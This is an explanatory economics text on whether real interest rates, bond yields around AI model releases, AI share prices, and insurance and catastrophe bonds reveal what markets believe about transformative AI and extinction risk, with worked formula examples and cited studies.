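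### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years, or if they expect to be ten times richer. If many people hold either belief, they save less and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

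This works for interest rates even though it fails for an extinction contract. When Ben chose between a No contract and Treasury bills, both would have been worthless after extinction, so the risk didn't affect his choice. A saver instead chooses between a bond and, say, a holiday this year, which she enjoys even if the world ends later.

Suppose a lender would normally lend $100 for a year in return for $102.50. If there is a 2% chance that nobody will be alive next year, she needs $102.50 ÷ 0.98, or about $104.60, to be equally willing. The risk adds about two percentage points to the interest rate.

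A standard approximation combines the reasons for saving:

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *θg*

- *r* is the long-term real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
- *h* is the chance of extinction each year.
- *θ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, such as being poor now and rich later.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Chow and colleagues include *h* in *ρ*, but separating them makes the effect of extinction easier to see. In the table, *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1.

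| What savers expect | *h* | *g* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no extinction risk | 0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Faster growth and no extinction risk | 0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Explosive growth and no extinction risk | 0% | 30% | 31% |

A rate of 4.5% could therefore mean that savers expect extinction or that they expect rapid economic growth. Chow and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they were asking only whether investors expect AI to transform the world, and either outcome would raise rates.

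### What today's rates imply

In their original forum post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but, in his view, still within the normal historical range. He thought this showed that markets don't confidently expect growth of 30% a year soon, but said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

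Moderate extinction risks are hard to detect too. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is equivalent to a little over 1% a year. If all savers agreed with him, the 10-year interest rate would be about one percentage point higher. The 30-year rate would rise by only a third of a point if the danger ended after the first decade. If people who owned a tenth of the world's wealth agreed with him and everyone else saw no risk, the 10-year rate would rise by roughly a tenth of a point.

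To calculate *h* from the 2.75% rate, a reader has to choose values for the other terms in the formula. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 1.5%, *h* is 0.25% a year, or about a 7% chance of extinction over 30 years. Raising growth to 1.75% reduces *h* to zero. With growth at 1.5% and *θ* at 0.5, *h* is 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. With the same growth and *θ* at 2, the formula gives a rate of 4% before adding any risk, so *h* would have to be negative.

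All of these values for *θ* are within the range economists use, so the same bond price can support almost any view of AI.

### Does the theory fit the evidence?

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the theory with bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and with professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates tended to be about half a point higher. The link was statistically significant in nearly every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates.

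The evidence on extinction is indirect and comes from how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Young people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But they are about individual deaths, and someone who expects to die soon may still save money to leave to children. Extinction would remove that motive too, so its effect on saving could be larger if people took the danger seriously.

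Cold War surveys offer the theory little support, although they should be more relevant because they asked about a threat to whole populations. According to Chow and colleagues, most of these studies link fear of nuclear war to higher saving, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and one links it to lower saving. The studies are also only correlational.

### Who would correct the rate?

One well-informed trader can profit by correcting a wrong price on an ordinary contract, but would find it harder to profit from an interest rate that doesn't reflect the risk of extinction.

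Suppose Clara thinks the 30-year real rate should be 4.75% instead of 2.75%. A bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years costs about 44 cents at 2.75% and 25 cents at 4.75%. Clara can borrow the bond, sell it, and buy it back later for 25 cents, making a profit of about 19 cents. But the price falls only if other investors come to agree with her, and she gains only if they do while she still has time to spend the money. She is in much the same position as Anna, who hoped to sell her Yes contract during a scare.

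Clara could also act on her belief by saving less. If millions of people did this, interest rates would rise without anyone betting against anyone else, so bond prices could reflect beliefs about extinction that the price of an extinction contract can't. But one person's spending has no visible effect on world interest rates. Rates therefore depend on what most owners of wealth believe, and a few specialists with good reasons for alarm would hardly move them.

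People who fear AI may not save less, because most of them still have to plan for growing old. Some might save more because they also worry about losing their jobs to AI.

That last reaction can be large enough to hide the fear of extinction. When future growth is uncertain, economists allow for precautionary saving by subtracting half of *θ*² times the variance of growth from the formula. If *θ* is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, they subtract 2² × 0.1² ÷ 2, or two percentage points. That would cancel the whole effect of a 2% yearly risk of extinction.

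### Does faster growth always raise rates?

Several economists doubt the growth half of the argument. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth is not a single thing. An earlier post, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), notes that real returns seem to have fallen over centuries despite bursts of high productivity. It also questions whether owners of capital capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions such as Gutenberg's printing press.

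Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which AI lowers interest rates instead of raising them. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. This can happen, for example, if AI enriches shareholders while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.

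US Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates, according to *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise rates because companies will borrow to invest and households, expecting higher wages, will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, thinks AI will lower costs enough for the Fed to keep rates lower without causing inflation.

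If growth had no effect on rates, a rise in rates would be easier to interpret as fear of extinction. Chow and colleagues describe two such cases, one in which people care only about being richer than their neighbours and another in which new products keep extra money as valuable as before. In both, the prospect of extinction still raises rates, but the prospect of a boom does not affect them. Maresca's result is less helpful, because an expected boom that lowered rates could offset the rise caused by a growing fear of extinction.

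### How bond yields moved when AI companies released new models

If investors feared extinction, news of faster AI progress should push real yields up. So far it seems to have done the opposite.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release. Over 30 days on each side, it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

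The researchers also checked whether Metaculus users moved their forecast dates for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

In a simple model like the one above, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If a lower chance of an extreme outcome explained the whole fall in yields, the annual chance would have dropped by about 0.1 percentage points with each release and by 2.93 points over all 30, so it would have had to start at almost 3%. But by Chow and colleagues' figure, the 10-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with so high a chance.

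Andrews and Farboodi found another reason to doubt this explanation by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. Both are worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in extinction risk alone should move their prices by the same percentage. But the ratio between the two prices changed at longer maturities, so something other than extinction risk must have contributed, perhaps lower expected inflation.

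The researchers list several other possible causes. AI might shift wealth towards rich people who save more of it, or make government debt safer by raising future tax revenue. The evidence for safer debt is weak, because the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved.

The effect on yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rise could mean that investors consider open models more dangerous, or that they expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, which would raise rates through growth.

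Christensen and Rudebusch used a narrower window of three days around each AI release to study the natural rate of interest, the real rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which the two economists call a puzzle. The four estimates they used fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from Fed meetings for none of it.

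Hubinger's estimate would also add about one percentage point to the 10-year rate if everyone believed it. Investors could in principle have priced in that fear gradually, between the dates that researchers chose to study. No evidence suggests that they did, but an unexplained movement of this size shows how easily a serious fear could go unnoticed in bond prices.

### Why AI share prices are a poor guide

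AI companies' share prices have the same problems as interest rates, plus others, though newspapers follow them much more closely than inflation-linked bonds. Chow and colleagues point out in an appendix to their post that every share price depends partly on interest rates, because investors discount future profits.

Suppose a company pays a dividend of $4 a share, investors want a 6% return, and they expect the dividend to grow by 2% a year. A common formula values the share at the dividend divided by the difference between the two rates:

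$4 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = $100

If investors now see a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they want a 7% return and the price falls to $80. But if the same news about AI also leads them to expect 3% growth in dividends, the price returns to $100. Someone who watched only the share price would conclude that nothing had changed.

Growth across the economy would raise interest rates too. If *θ* is above 1, rates rise more than growth does, so faster growth can lower the average share price. And an AI company's owners may not receive the profits from a transformative system, because a competitor might build it or a government might take it over.

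Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index of large American companies and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia changed little around the releases that moved bond yields. Hopes and fears may have cancelled out, or investors may have already known what to expect.

Companies' spending on AI is a clearer sign that they expect a boom. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But that spending isn't evidence that they consider AI safe. A company that borrows to build a data centre has to consider how it would repay its lenders if AI disappoints, but it would have no lenders to repay if AI caused extinction.

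### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a direct reason to estimate the chance of an AI accident, but they can also refuse to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one to a business's general liability policy no longer pays for injuries or damage arising from generative AI.

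Other insurers sell special cover, such as the policies that the start-up Armilla began offering in 2025 for companies whose AI tools make costly errors. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back these policies. A typical claim might come from a customer who lost money because of a chatbot's mistake. Each premium depends on one company's products and contracts, so it is little help in estimating the chance of a disaster that affects thousands of companies at once.

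Insurers fear that kind of disaster most, because all the claims arrive together. They can pass some of the risk to investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. Investors might put $100 million into a separate account, where it earns interest, and the insurer pays them an extra 5% a year. If the disaster happens, the insurer uses the $100 million to pay claims; otherwise, the investors get it back. As with an event contract, the full payout is set aside from the start.

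An investor who cared only about average profit would accept a 5% annual return on a catastrophe bond if the chance of losing everything was about 5%. But most investors want a higher return for taking the risk, so the true chance of loss on a bond paying 5% might be only 2%. Even so, catastrophe bonds can be traded, and a rise in the return buyers demand can be a useful warning.

The bonds closest to covering AI risk are probably those that cover cyberattacks. The insurer Beazley sold the first of these, worth $45 million, in January 2023 to cover claims above $300 million. An attack by an AI system or by human hackers might trigger such a bond, so its price combines both risks. No catastrophe bond limited to AI accidents appears to be on the market.

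The prices of these bonds also don't show whether investors expect a large disaster or an enormous one, because investors who have lost their $100 million lose nothing more if the damage is a thousand times greater. A bond on human extinction would have the same flaw as the extinction contract, so its price wouldn't track the risk of extinction.

### Losses that nobody has covered

No payment could compensate anyone for extinction, so the lack of a contract on it doesn't leave people less protected, but the lack of contracts on smaller disasters does.

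A hospital group whose insurer has excluded AI losses could buy Yes contracts on an AI failure, as in the earlier cyberattack example. But to cover a $10 million loss at 2 cents a contract, it would need other traders to put up $9.8 million on the No side. That is hundreds of times what Kalshi's contract on an AI pause had drawn by February 2026. The contract would also pay only if the failure met its written terms, so a hospital that lost money in a local power cut might get nothing because the terms required a national one.

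The hospital could instead bet against the shares of an AI company, but that would protect it only if the shares fell. They might not fall if another company had built the faulty system or if investors expected the government to rescue the industry. Without a better hedge, the hospital has to keep money in reserve or accept the risk.

Some of the possible harm would have no price even if every hospital could buy insurance. If an AI company worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most $50 billion, and its insurer would pay no more than the policy limit. The victims would bear most of the loss. Neither the company nor its insurer expects to pay that part, so they have no financial reason to include it in a share price or a premium.
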